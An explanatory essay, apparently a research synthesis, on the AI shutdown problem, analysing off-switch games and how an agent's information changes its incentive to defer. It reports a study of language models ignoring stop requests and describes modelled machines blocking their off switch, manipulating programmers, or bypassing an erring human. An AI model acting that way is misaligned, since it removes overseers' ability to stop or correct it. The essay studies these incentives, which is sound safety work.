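# Whether reducing an AI agent's information makes it more or less willing to resist shutdown

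## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

The shutdown problem is how to build an artificial agent that stops when a human tells it to, doesn't prevent the human from telling it to, and otherwise does its work well. Research on it is mostly mathematical. Researchers define a small game between a person and a machine, then work out what a machine that competently pursues its goal would do about its off switch. One proposed remedy is to make the machine unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to leave the switch alone, since the person reaching for it may know better. The question is whether this holds as a general rule, so that the less a machine knows, the more readily it will let a human stop it.

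The rule does not hold in general. Taking information away from a machine can make it more willing to resist shutdown, less willing, or neither, depending on which information it loses and what the human knows. A theorem supports the rule when the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows, but the rule fails in some games where each side has seen something the other has not.

Current systems sometimes ignore requests to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models by asking them to stop partway through software tasks. Each model disobeyed more often on at least one set of tasks when it could not check who had sent the request. The rate of disobedience for one of them, Qwen 3.8 27B, rose from 11.7% to 47.5%.

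### Why a machine might resist its off switch

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) was the first formal treatment of the problem. Its argument does not assume a survival instinct, only a machine that ranks its options by how much of its goal it expects to achieve. For almost any goal, the machine will achieve more while running than while idle, so any step that makes shutdown less likely increases how much it expects to achieve.

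An obvious fix is to award points for shutting down on request, but the machine's incentives then depend heavily on the size of the award. Suppose finishing a job scores 10, shutting down on request scores 3, and the programmers will press the button with probability one half. A machine that leaves the button alone has an expected score of 6.5. If it can block the button for a loss of 1 point, its expected score is 9, so it blocks the button. If shutting down scores 20 instead, leaving the button alone has an expected score of 15 and making sure that somebody presses it scores 20, so the machine gains by alarming its programmers. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general form. The machine lacks a reason to interfere only when the two outcomes are worth about the same to it.

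How much this argument proves is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. An agent that also gives weight to human wishes could do best by stopping, and nobody can predict whether it will stop without knowing its goals and their weights. He adds that a request to stop should raise the agent's estimate of the chance that carrying on would end badly.

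*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) based its remedy on much the same idea. It gave the machine the goal of doing well by the human but left it uncertain about what would be good for her. If she presses the switch, she reveals that she expects to be better off without the machine's action, which is the information it needs. A lightning strike that stopped the machine would reveal nothing about what she expects. Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out how. It will investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it will still resist anyone who tries to switch it off to end the drugging. The machine is uncertain about which drugs work better, but not about the part of the goal that the programmers got wrong.

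### A box of old paper

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the off-switch game, a model in which a machine has three possible moves. For example, a robot finds a box of old paper in the hall and could take it out for recycling. If the owner has finished with the paper, taking it out is worth 4 to her. If the box holds something she wants to keep, she loses 6. If the box stays, the payoff is 0. The robot can act unilaterally by taking the box out without giving her the chance to stop it, which represents resisting shutdown in these models. It can defer by proposing to take the box out and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off.

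These numbers are a common payoff, meaning that the owner and the robot both try to make the same number as large as possible. This assumption is generous because it gives the robot no interests of its own to defend. If the robot still bypasses the owner, it does so because that raises the payoff for both.

A belief, in these models, is a set of probabilities. Suppose the robot believes there is a 70% chance that the owner has finished with the paper. The expected payoff of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, so acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because the owner knows what she wants and stops the robot if she hasn't finished with the paper. The incentive to defer, written Δ, is the expected payoff of waiting minus that of the best alternative. Here it is 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8.

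An observation is whatever a player learns about the situation before choosing. Suppose boxes of newspapers and boxes of letters turn up equally often, and the owner has finished with 95% of the newspaper boxes and 45% of the letter boxes. If the robot's camera is good enough to tell newspapers from letters, the robot believes there is a 95% chance that the owner has finished with a newspaper box and a 45% chance for a letter box. With a worse camera, the two kinds of box look alike, so the two observations merge into one and the robot's belief is the average, 70%.

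| What the robot can see | Chance the owner has finished with it | Act at once | Wait | Switch itself off | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 95% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Letters | 45% | −1.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Only that it is paper | 70% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) defines one set of observations as less informative than another if it can be produced from the other by merging observations or adding random noise. A camera that mistakes letters for newspapers one time in ten adds noise of this kind. In one of the paper's games, an assistant that repairs software can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs, while a poorer version can tell only whether it has "few" or "more than a few". The poorer reading can be worked out from the full one, but the difference between some and many can't be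 recovered from the poorer reading, so the second assistant is strictly less informed.

The definition leaves many cases unranked. A robot that can weigh the box and a robot that can see into it know different things, and possibly neither counts as knowing less. Merging leaves everything outside the robot unchanged, including the boxes, the owner's wishes and the odds.

### How strong the incentive is, and how often the machine waits

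The robot does best to wait in every row of the table. Its frequency of deferring, meaning the probability over all the situations in the model that it defers, is therefore 100% with either camera. But the incentive, Δ, averages 1.05 with the good camera and is 1.8 with the bad one. Somebody who measured only Δ would conclude that ignorance had made the robot more deferential, even though its choices had not changed.

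Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the same pattern for a machine whose belief is a bell curve. As the curve narrows, Δ approaches zero. If the human always chooses what is best for her, Δ never falls below zero, so waiting is never the wrong choice. A small Δ starts to matter when waiting has a drawback. If each question reduced the payoff by 0.5, the robot with the good camera would stop asking about newspapers but keep asking about letters, and its frequency of deferring would drop to one half. The robot with the bad camera would still ask every time.

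Garber and colleagues count a machine as waiting less often only if it has stopped waiting after some observations and has not started waiting after any new ones.

### Caution and deference

Suppose the owner is away and cannot answer, so the robot can only take the box out or switch itself off. With the good camera, it takes out newspapers but switches itself off when it finds letters, because switching off is worth 0 and taking out letters is worth −1.5. With the bad camera, it takes out every box, because doing so is worth 1.0 on average. It therefore removes letters that it would have left in the hall with the good camera, and its average payoff drops from 1.75 to 1.0.

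The same two outcomes are possible in the off-switch game when the human's answers are so unreliable that waiting for them has no benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine then relies on its own best guess, acting if the expected value of the action is positive and switching itself off if it is negative. Knowing that a machine has stopped deferring therefore doesn't tell us whether it has become reckless or timid. The owner has no more control over a timid machine than over a reckless one. The robot that shuts down when faced with the box of letters does so without consulting its owner, who would have been glad to have the box gone in 45% of cases.

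Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) defends designing machines that aim at their own shutdown. One objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that such a machine might manipulate people into switching it off, so the decision would not really be theirs. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) makes a related distinction between a machine's decision to obey an instruction to stop and the shutdown itself, which they define to include any further agents the machine has set running. The off-switch game does not separate the two, because a machine that waits for the human's decision does stop when told to.

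### What the machine may not know

The robot in the hall might not know what the owner wants, such as whether the letters still mean anything to her. It might also not know facts about the world, such as whether the recycling lorry has already been. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the switch would still be useful even if the machine knew the human's wishes perfectly, because a machine that lacks a key fact can still choose a course that the human knows to be disastrous.

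Both gaps leave the robot unsure of the payoff of taking the box out, and they differ in who can fill them. The owner naturally knows her own wishes best, but she may know less than the robot about the state of the box. If the robot has lifted the lid and found mould spreading to the floorboards, the mould is private information, meaning that one player has observed it and the other has not. The owner then says yes or no without knowing everything relevant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human knows everything relevant to the decision, while Garber and colleagues give each player separate observations, so either may know something the other doesn't.

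A machine might also not account for its shutdown button at all, in which case it would have no reason to disable the button. Soares and colleagues studied a closely related case, a scoring rule that fully compensates a machine for whatever it loses by shutting down. They proved that, until the moment when the programmers either press the button or don't, such a machine behaves exactly like one that assigns no probability to a press. It won't give up anything to prevent a press, but it also won't accept even a small loss to make sure that the equipment it builds obeys a stop command.

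A machine that counts only the cases in which its shutdown button stays up can also have a reason to press the button itself. For example, if it scores 10 when a coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, its expected score from watching the coin is 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it counts only the cases in which the coin lands heads, and its expected score rises to 10. So it builds the arm and shuts itself down whenever the coin lands tails, without any human deciding that it should.

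### Incomplete beliefs and false ones

The robot with the bad camera has an incomplete but correct belief, because the owner has finished with 70% of the boxes that look like paper to it. If a robot can see that it is looking at letters but still believes there is a 70% chance that the owner has finished with the box, its belief is false. It expects 1.0 from taking the box out, but the true average is −1.5.

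Much of the argument for ignorance as a safeguard depends on distinguishing these two. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a machine defers in the off-switch game only if its uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the real odds, and if it treats the human's choices as reasonably good evidence of what she wants. The paper cites a result by the researcher Ryan Carey showing that a machine with wrong initial assumptions about the human's values or rationality can keep resisting correction within the framework meant to prevent such resistance.

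A false belief can also make a machine too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who wants a deferential product and programs the machine to treat its evidence about the customer as noisier than it is. This raises Δ, as the designer hoped. But the machine is most useful to the customer when its uncertainty is exactly what the evidence warrants. Beyond that point, more uncertainty makes it less useful because it chooses worse actions to propose. In their simulations, the loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from.

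## The theorem behind the intuition: a human who knows all that the machine knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that bypassing a human who knows what an action is worth, and always answers accordingly, never improves a machine's expected result. Their model also implies that losing observations, on average, either strengthens the machine's incentive to defer or leaves it unchanged. Both results depend on the human knowing everything relevant that the machine knows.

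### The game in symbols

The box of old paper had only two possible payoffs, 4 and −6. In general, an action may be worth any amount to the human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call that amount U. The common payoff then depends on the machine's move and on what the human would decide if asked:

| Machine's move | Human would allow the action | Human would switch the machine off |
|---|---|---|
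| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Shutdown always pays 0 because U measures how much better or worse the action is than stopping.

The human knows U, while the machine knows only how likely each value is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models this with an extra player, Nature, which draws U at random before the machine moves. Only the human sees the result, and she cannot describe it to the machine directly.

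Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U, and let E stand for the average over the machine's belief. The expected payoff of waiting is then E[π(U) × U]. The best alternative pays E[U] or 0, whichever is larger, so the incentive to defer is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

A rational human, in this model, allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore pays U or 0, whichever is larger, and the formula becomes:

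Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max{E[U], 0}

The two terms differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. The human chooses the better outcome separately for each value of U, whereas a machine acting alone must make one choice for all the values it considers possible.

### Why waiting is never the worse choice

By Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Δ is never negative if the human is rational. If the machine also gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, Δ is positive.

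The proof has three cases, depending on the value of U. If the action is good, waiting and acting both yield U, while switching off yields 0. If the action is bad, waiting and switching off both yield 0, while acting yields less. If U is 0, all three moves yield the same. Waiting does at least as well as the alternatives in every case, so it also does at least as well on average. When both good and bad actions are possible, waiting is strictly better on average than either alternative, because it keeps the good actions and avoids the bad ones.

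The first part of the theorem holds for any probabilities the machine assigns, including wrong ones. If a machine is 99% sure that an action is good when it is almost certainly bad, the machine will still expect to do best by waiting, as long as it trusts the human's answer. Calibration becomes important when the human may answer wrongly. With a rational human, it matters much less than *The Veto Variable* suggests by making calibrated uncertainty a condition of deference.

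The second part of the theorem does not apply to a machine that is wrongly certain of U. Corollary 1 does, because it covers any machine that is certain of U, whether or not it is right. If such a machine is sure that U equals some positive number u, it expects u from acting and π(u) × u from waiting, so Δ = −u × (1 − π(u)). If u is negative, it expects 0 from switching itself off, so Δ = u × π(u). Neither expression can be above zero, and each reaches zero only if the human is sure to give the right answer. Waiting is therefore optimal for such a machine only if the human is rational.

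Δ is exactly zero in this case, not positive as Wängberg and colleagues describe it, so the machine is indifferent between waiting and doing what it already believes to be right. If it is certain that an action is worth 40 and there is a 1% chance that the human will refuse by mistake, Δ falls to −0.4 and the machine does better by acting without waiting.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the theorem to a more realistic setting. The human communicates her preferences, and the machine estimates them with a machine-learning model before it chooses. If she is fully rational, the machine again never disables its off switch.

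### Booking a hotel room

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes that U could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. The average is 10, so if Rob had to decide alone, it would book the hotel.

If Rob asks first, Alice agrees in 60% of cases, and the booking is worth 30 on average in those cases. In the other 40% she refuses and the payoff is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 8.

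The benefit comes from the link between Alice's answer and what the hotel is worth to her. Suppose a faulty booking system blocked 40% of Rob's requests at random. Rob would be stopped just as often, but submitting the request would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that if the human's answer does not depend on U, waiting can never be better than the machine's best alternative.

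Neth then makes Rob more confident. U now ranges from −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40, while asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is still better, but Δ is only 0.5.

Both ranges are 100 wide, so Rob is equally unsure of the exact value of U in the two versions, but the expected harm from booking without asking differs. With the range from −40 to 60, 40% of bookings would be bad and would lose 20 on average, so the expected harm, which equals Δ, is 0.4 × 20 = 8. With the range from −10 to 90, 10% would be bad and would lose 5 on average, so Δ is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. For a machine that would otherwise act, Δ is always the probability of a bad action multiplied by the average loss from one. For a machine that would otherwise switch itself off, Δ is the probability of a good action multiplied by the average gain.

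Uncertainty therefore creates an incentive to defer only if it leaves open whether the action is good or bad. If Rob knew that the hotel was worth between 20 and 90 to Alice, it would still be very unsure how much she would enjoy it, but Δ would be zero because she would say yes in every case.

For the bell-curve beliefs that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted, with mean μ, standard deviation σ and a rational human, their equations reduce to:

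Δ = σ × φ(μ/σ) − |μ| × Φ(−|μ|/σ)

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the curve that lies to the left of x. The formula gives these values:

| Standard deviation | Δ with mean 1 | Δ with mean 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.52 |

Δ rises as the curve widens and falls as its mean moves away from zero. A mean of −1 gives the same values of Δ as a mean of 1, although at −1 the machine's best alternative is to switch itself off.

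### What happens on average when the machine sees less

In the table, the machine's belief gets wider while its best guess stays fixed. But an observation usually changes both the best guess and the spread, so to find the effect of losing one, we have to average over everything the machine might have observed.

Suppose the machine makes an observation O before it chooses. Its best guess is then E[U | O], the average value of U given what it has seen. Waiting still pays max(U, 0), because the human's answer depends on U and not on what the machine saw. The best alternative pays E[U | O] or 0, whichever is larger. Averaged over all possible observations, the incentive to defer is:

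average Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − E[max(E[U | O], 0)]

How much the machine observes affects only the second term, which is the payoff it could expect if it always decided alone.

When two observations merge, the new best guess is a weighted average of the old ones. For the robot with the box of paper, replacing the good camera with the bad one lowered the payoff of deciding alone from 1.75 to 1.0. Waiting is worth 2.8 on average with either camera, so the average Δ rose from 1.05 to 1.8.

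This follows from Jensen's inequality. When a function's graph bends upwards, as that of max(x, 0) does at zero, applying the function to an average never gives more than averaging the function's values. Merging observations therefore never raises the payoff that the machine could get alone. Adding noise never raises it either, because the best guess after a noisy reading is also a weighted average of the original best guesses. So when the human is rational and knows U, removing observations never lowers the average Δ.

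This follows from the model, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't state it as a theorem. They compared Theorem 1 to an older result, that free information never has a negative expected value. Neth sketches I. J. Good's 1967 proof of that result. A person who maximises expected payoff, and who is certain to update correctly on evidence, can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. In Good's theorem the person who learns also makes the choice, whereas a deferring machine lets the human choose. With a rational human this makes no difference, because a machine that learned her answer would make the same choice.

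Research planners use the same calculation. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* considers a health policy whose benefit is the number of strokes it prevents minus 500, while doing nothing has a benefit of 0. The value of perfect information is the expected benefit of choosing with full knowledge, minus the expected benefit of the best choice given current knowledge. When the human is rational, Δ has exactly this form, with asking her in place of running a perfect study.

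*Beyond expected values* (2023) also calculates the value of an imperfect study, by averaging the best expected payoff over all possible measurements and subtracting the best payoff available without one. For the robot with the box, the good camera is an imperfect study worth 1.75 − 1.0 = 0.75 if the robot decides alone, and it lowers the average Δ by the same 0.75. A machine gains less from the human's answer when it can find out more for itself.

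The reduction can be large. If a machine's belief is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, Δ is 0.40. A measurement that halves the standard deviation lowers the average Δ to 0.09.

### A single observation can raise the incentive

The result holds on average, but not for every observation. Suppose Rob believes that U, the hotel's worth to Alice, is between −10 and 90, and then learns whether U is below 20.

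| What Rob learns | Probability | Book at once | Ask Alice | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| U is below 20 | 30% | 5 | 6.67 | 1.67 |
| U is 20 or more | 70% | 55 | 55 | 0 |

If U is below 20, it lies between −10 and 20. Alice would agree to the booking in two thirds of these cases, and it would then be worth 10 to her on average, so asking is worth 6.67. Learning that U is below 20 more than triples Δ. If U can be this low only because of a building site next door, hiding the site from Rob would weaken its incentive to ask in exactly the cases where the booking might be a mistake.

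The average Δ is still 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.5, the same as when Rob learns nothing, because Rob, deciding alone, would book in either case. Information lowers the average only if it sometimes changes what the machine would do without the human.

If Rob instead learned whether U was below 5, the average Δ would fall from 0.5, its value when Rob learns nothing, to about 0.13. In the 15% of cases where U is below 5, the booking is worth −2.5 on average, so Rob would drop the plan if it had to decide alone. Asking is worth 0.83, which raises Δ to 0.83 in those cases, but Δ is zero in the other 85%.

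In all of these cases, asking Alice is never worse for Rob than not asking. However, when Δ is zero, Rob does equally well by booking at once, and the theorem doesn't determine which it will choose. Suppose Rob books at once whenever it is indifferent. Then it asks Alice only 30% of the time if it learns whether U is below 20, but always asks if it learns nothing.

Removing observations may make such a machine defer more often, but never less often. This is because it is indifferent after a merged observation only if it would have been indifferent after each of the original ones.

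Alice's expected payoff is 40.5 whether or not Rob learns anything, because Rob books without asking only when she is certain to agree. Rob's knowledge would affect her payoff if Rob also had to choose which hotel to propose.

### When the human is uncertain too

So far, Alice has known exactly what the hotel is worth to her. Garber and colleagues showed that the argument doesn't require this. It still holds if the machine's observations are redundant, meaning that they add no information about the situation beyond what the human's observations already provide.

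Suppose Alice has read every review of the hotel and Rob has read only some of them. Neither knows whether the room will be noisy, so Alice may agree to a booking she later regrets. Rob still has no reason to bypass her, because it has no information that could improve her decision.

Garber and colleagues proved that when the human knows everything the machine knows, there is always an optimal policy pair in which the machine waits every time. An optimal policy pair is a decision rule for the human and one for the machine that together give the highest expected common payoff. The proof relies on the fact that the player with the more informative observations can decide alone at least as well as the two can together.

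The result for averages also carries over. Alice's best guess replaces U in the formula, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. If Rob reads fewer of the reviews that Alice has read, its average incentive to defer will still rise or stay the same. If Rob has read a review that Alice has not, its observations may not be redundant, and the guarantee that it can always defer no longer applies.

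## Calculations with a human who errs or is costly to ask

So far we have assumed that the human answers as well as her information allows and that asking her has no downside. If either assumption fails, even a machine with exactly her goals can have a reason to bypass her. Taking information away from it can then make it defer less often, even when she knows everything it knows.

### A human who errs when little is at stake

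Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a "noisily rational" human, who usually gets important decisions right and often gets trivial ones wrong. The probability that she allows an action worth U is:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The parameter β measures how unreliable she is. When it is close to zero, she behaves like the rational human of the theorem, and when it is very large, her answer is a coin toss. With β = 7, she mistakenly refuses an action worth 10 about 19% of the time, but she refuses an action worth 50 less than 0.1% of the time.

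The paper plots Δ for a machine whose belief follows a bell curve, varying β and the curve's standard deviation, σ. Δ is largest when the machine is unsure and the human is reliable, and smallest when the machine is sure and the human is unreliable. Where Δ is below zero, the machine follows its own best guess, μ, instead of waiting. If μ is zero, waiting is optimal for every β and σ, because a machine with no view either way can't expect to do better by acting alone than by following even random answers.

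Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car. The car is certain that it should drive there safely, while the child is unreliable and would hardly understand a fault in the driving, let alone respond to it well.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* uses a slightly different human, who misjudges values by a random amount that follows a bell curve. If her error has standard deviation s and doing nothing is worth 0, the paper's result reduces to:

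Δ = (σ²/T) × φ(μ/T) − |μ| × Φ(−|μ|/T), where T = √(σ² + s²)

With s = 0 this is the formula for a rational human. For a machine whose best guess is 1, it gives:

| Human's error (s) | Δ with σ = 1 | Δ with σ = 2 | Δ with σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| 2 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| 4 | −0.31 | −0.06 | 0.68 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also split Δ into a gain and a loss. For any bell-curve belief:

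Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which her chance of approving rises with the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because she is more likely to allow better actions. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. For σ = 2 and s = 2 in the table, the gain is 0.53 and the loss is 0.36, for a net gain of 0.17. If better actions made her less likely to approve on average, the first term would be negative and the machine would never wait.

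When the human errs, a little uncertainty can weaken the machine's incentive to preserve its off switch, contrary to the paper's summary that more uncertainty strengthens it. Suppose the machine's best guess is that the action is worth 3, and s is 1. Δ is −0.004 if the machine is certain, −0.021 if σ is 1, and +0.021 if σ is 2. A little doubt raises the chance that the action is worth only about 1, and the human often refuses such actions by mistake. With more doubt, harmful actions become likely enough for her refusals to be useful.

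### Other beliefs and other mistakes

Wängberg and colleagues let the machine hold any belief about U, not just a bell curve, and don't assume a particular pattern of mistakes. They treat the human as a fully rational player who pursues her own interests with some probability and otherwise pursues the exact opposite. Because she has only two possible answers, giving the wrong one is the same as giving the right one for the opposite goal. This lets them analyse an irrational human with standard game theory, which assumes rational players.

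The machine's best move then depends on five numbers. These are the chance that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the chance that the human answers correctly in each of the two cases. Waiting is worth:

P(good) × P(right answer | good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(wrong answer | bad) × average loss

The last term of the theorem as printed uses the probability of a right answer, but it should use the probability of a wrong one, as the proof does. The corrected theorem implies that waiting is better than acting when the harm the human would rightly stop exceeds the benefit she would wrongly block.

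Wängberg and colleagues overstate this result when they present it as a complete account for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary irrationality. Multiplying the averages is exact only if the human's error rate doesn't depend on how good or how bad the action is, but a noisily rational human errs mostly when little is at stake. For example, if U is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90 and β is 7, the value of waiting calculated from the five numbers is 38.15, while the true value is 39.96.

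*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* objects instead that a human who minimises her own utility is an odd model of irrationality. In its own model, the human errs only by failing to tell similar options apart. It proves that uncertainty is then necessary for the machine to defer to her but not sufficient, because the uncertainty must also be large enough relative to her errors. The paper advises against estimating human preferences with models that give a single best guess and no measure of uncertainty.

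With more than one machine, the effect of human error can reverse. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two machines that can each act or ask a human for supervision. If each machine has a move that is best whatever the other does, and is unsure only which move that is, a less rational human gives it less reason to ask. But the machines may also be unsure whether they are in a conflict like rock-paper-scissors, where each one's best move depends on the other's. In parts of that game, a machine asks more often as the human becomes less rational. The paper calls this result counterintuitive and offers no simple explanation, so it is hard to know how widely it applies.

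### Alice gives the wrong answer

Neth returns to the hotel that Alice would probably like, where U ranges from −10 to 90. When Alice's answer was reliable, booking at once was worth 40 and asking her was worth 40.5. In this version, her answer is wrong with probability ε, regardless of how much the hotel is worth to her.

A mistaken refusal loses a booking worth 45 on average, and a mistaken approval leads to one worth −5 on average. Each mistake therefore costs the size of U, which averages 41 over the whole range, so:

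Δ = 0.5 − 41ε

This reaches zero when ε is about 1.2%. If Alice errs more often than that, Rob does better to book without asking.

Neth gives several reasons to expect such errors. The machine might mishear the human, which better equipment might fix. But she might also lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or mislead the machine for strategic reasons. A machine programmed to ignore these possibilities would do worse at any task that depends on understanding people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

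A person might err less than 1.2% of the time on a simple yes-or-no question, but Neth argues that the more confident the machine is, the lower the error rate needed to justify acting without asking. If U ranged from −2 to 98, an error rate of about 0.04% would be enough to make booking at once the better choice.

The example also shows the difference between deferring to Alice and learning from her. At ε = 2%, asking her and obeying the answer is worth 39.68, while booking without asking is worth 40. Suppose Rob could instead hear her answer and then do as it liked. After a refusal, there is still a 15.5% chance that she would like the hotel, which makes the booking worth 45, and an 84.5% chance that she would not, which makes it worth −5. The booking is still worth 2.8 on average, so Rob would book anyway. Listening is therefore worth 40, the same as not asking, because no answer would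 change what Rob does. Good's theorem about free information still holds here, but it does not give Alice any control over the booking.

### Less information, then less deference

Neth's numbers also provide a counterexample to the rule that the less a machine knows, the more often it defers. The calculation below is based on his example but is not a result from his paper. It keeps ε at 2% and compares three versions of Rob.

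The first version knows exactly what the hotel is worth to Alice. Asking can only introduce mistakes, so it never asks.

In the second version, Rob knows only whether U is below 20. If it is, which happens in 30% of cases, booking is worth 5 and asking 6.5, so Rob asks. Otherwise, booking is worth 55 and asking 53.9, so Rob books.

The third version knows only that U is between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 39.68, so it never asks.

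| What Rob knows about U | Asks | Books at once | Switches itself off | Average Δ | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact value | 0% | 90% | 10% | −0.82 | 40.5 |
| Whether it is below 20 | 30% | 70% | 0% | −0.32 | 40.45 |
| Only the range | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.32 | 40 |

As Rob loses information, it goes from deferring 0% of the time to 30%, then back to 0%. The fall from 30% to 0% meets even the strict test of Garber and colleagues, because Rob stops deferring when U is below 20 and doesn't start deferring in any other case.

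As with a rational human, the average incentive to defer never falls as Rob's information is reduced. Alice's mistakes lower the average value of asking by the same amount for all three versions of Rob, because her answer depends only on U. But Δ can now be negative, so we can no longer predict from the average what Rob will do.

In the second version, Δ is 1.5 when U is below 20 and −1.1 otherwise. Rob would book in both cases if it had to decide alone, so if it can't tell them apart, its Δ is their weighted average, 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.7 × 1.1 = −0.32. Because this is negative, Rob never asks. For the robot with the box of old paper, with a penalty of 0.5 per question, the same kind of merging left Δ positive, so the robot with the bad camera asked every time. Having less information can therefore lead a robot to always ask or to never ask.

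Any error rate between about 1.2% and 20% produces the same three frequencies as 2%. The pattern also holds if Alice is noisily rational, so that her error rate varies with the stakes, for β between roughly 6.7 and 7.9. At β = 7, the Rob that knows only the range expects 39.96 from asking, less than from booking, so it books. The Rob that knows U is below 20 expects 5.20 from asking and 5 from booking, so it asks.

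Alice does best with the version of Rob that knows everything, although it never consults her. The version that knows least doesn't consult her either, and it books every hotel, including the 10% she would rather not have. If a hotel chain hid the price band from Rob to make it more cautious about unwanted bookings, Rob could stop asking about the doubtful cases.

### How unsure to make the machine

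A designer might instead program the machine to be less confident without changing its information. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, exaggerated doubt made a machine less useful. They conclude that an underconfident machine will be ineffective, but that an overconfident one will be hard to correct.

Too much doubt and too much confidence can lower the average payoff by different amounts. Suppose U really ranges from −10 to 90, but the designer has programmed Rob to believe that it ranges from −40 to 60. With Alice's error rate at 2%, Rob asks her and gets 39.68 on average, 0.32 less than the 40 it would get by booking at once. If the two ranges are reversed, Rob is too confident. It books at once and gets 10 on average, 7.48 less than the 17.48 it would get by asking. The loss from too much doubt is this small partly because Rob has only one hotel to propose.

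Neth is more pessimistic. The off-switch game appealed to researchers because nobody knows how to write down human preferences correctly, and a machine that always defers would not need them written down. If the human can err, whether the machine defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, and these beliefs are presumably just as hard to get right. Neth imagines a machine with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and doubts our answers enough, it goes ahead without asking.

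Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, expect human error to grow with the size of the plan under review. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) A person who can judge a single step may misjudge a plan with many steps that depend on what happens along the way. As a machine gets better at long plans, it therefore has less reason to trust a person's verdict on them.

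In the discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a reader argued that things are mostly fine if the machine knows exactly how the human errs, and that the real danger is a wrong model of her. One of the post's authors agreed that the danger is severe and doubted that anyone could eliminate it without fully simulating human minds. The reader is right about payoffs, because a Rob with accurate beliefs about Alice and her mistakes gets her the best average result by booking. But Rob still bypasses Alice when he books, so the argument is less reassuring about control.

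### The cost of asking

One way to reduce human error is to ask only about small, simple steps. Freedman and Gleave point out that this multiplies the number of questions. Each question takes up the human's time and attention, and the machine has to wait for the answer. They imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut itself off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would probably never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless.

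A cost for asking Alice affects the hotel example in much the same way as an error rate. Suppose she always answers correctly, but each question costs 1.

| What Rob knows about U | Book at once | Ask | What Rob does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range | 40 | 39.5 | Books |
| That it is below 20 | 5 | 5.67 | Asks |
| That it is 20 or more | 55 | 54 | Books |

A Rob that knows the exact value of U never asks, because asking has a cost and would tell it nothing new. The frequencies are again 0%, 30% and 0% as Rob loses information, for any cost between 0.5 and about 1.67. The rule can therefore fail even when the human never errs.

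*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* proves the general version of the first case. If messages cost anything, a machine that is certain of the human's preferences always bypasses her, even if she is fully rational. The paper advises people who value the off switch not to penalise messages to the machine.

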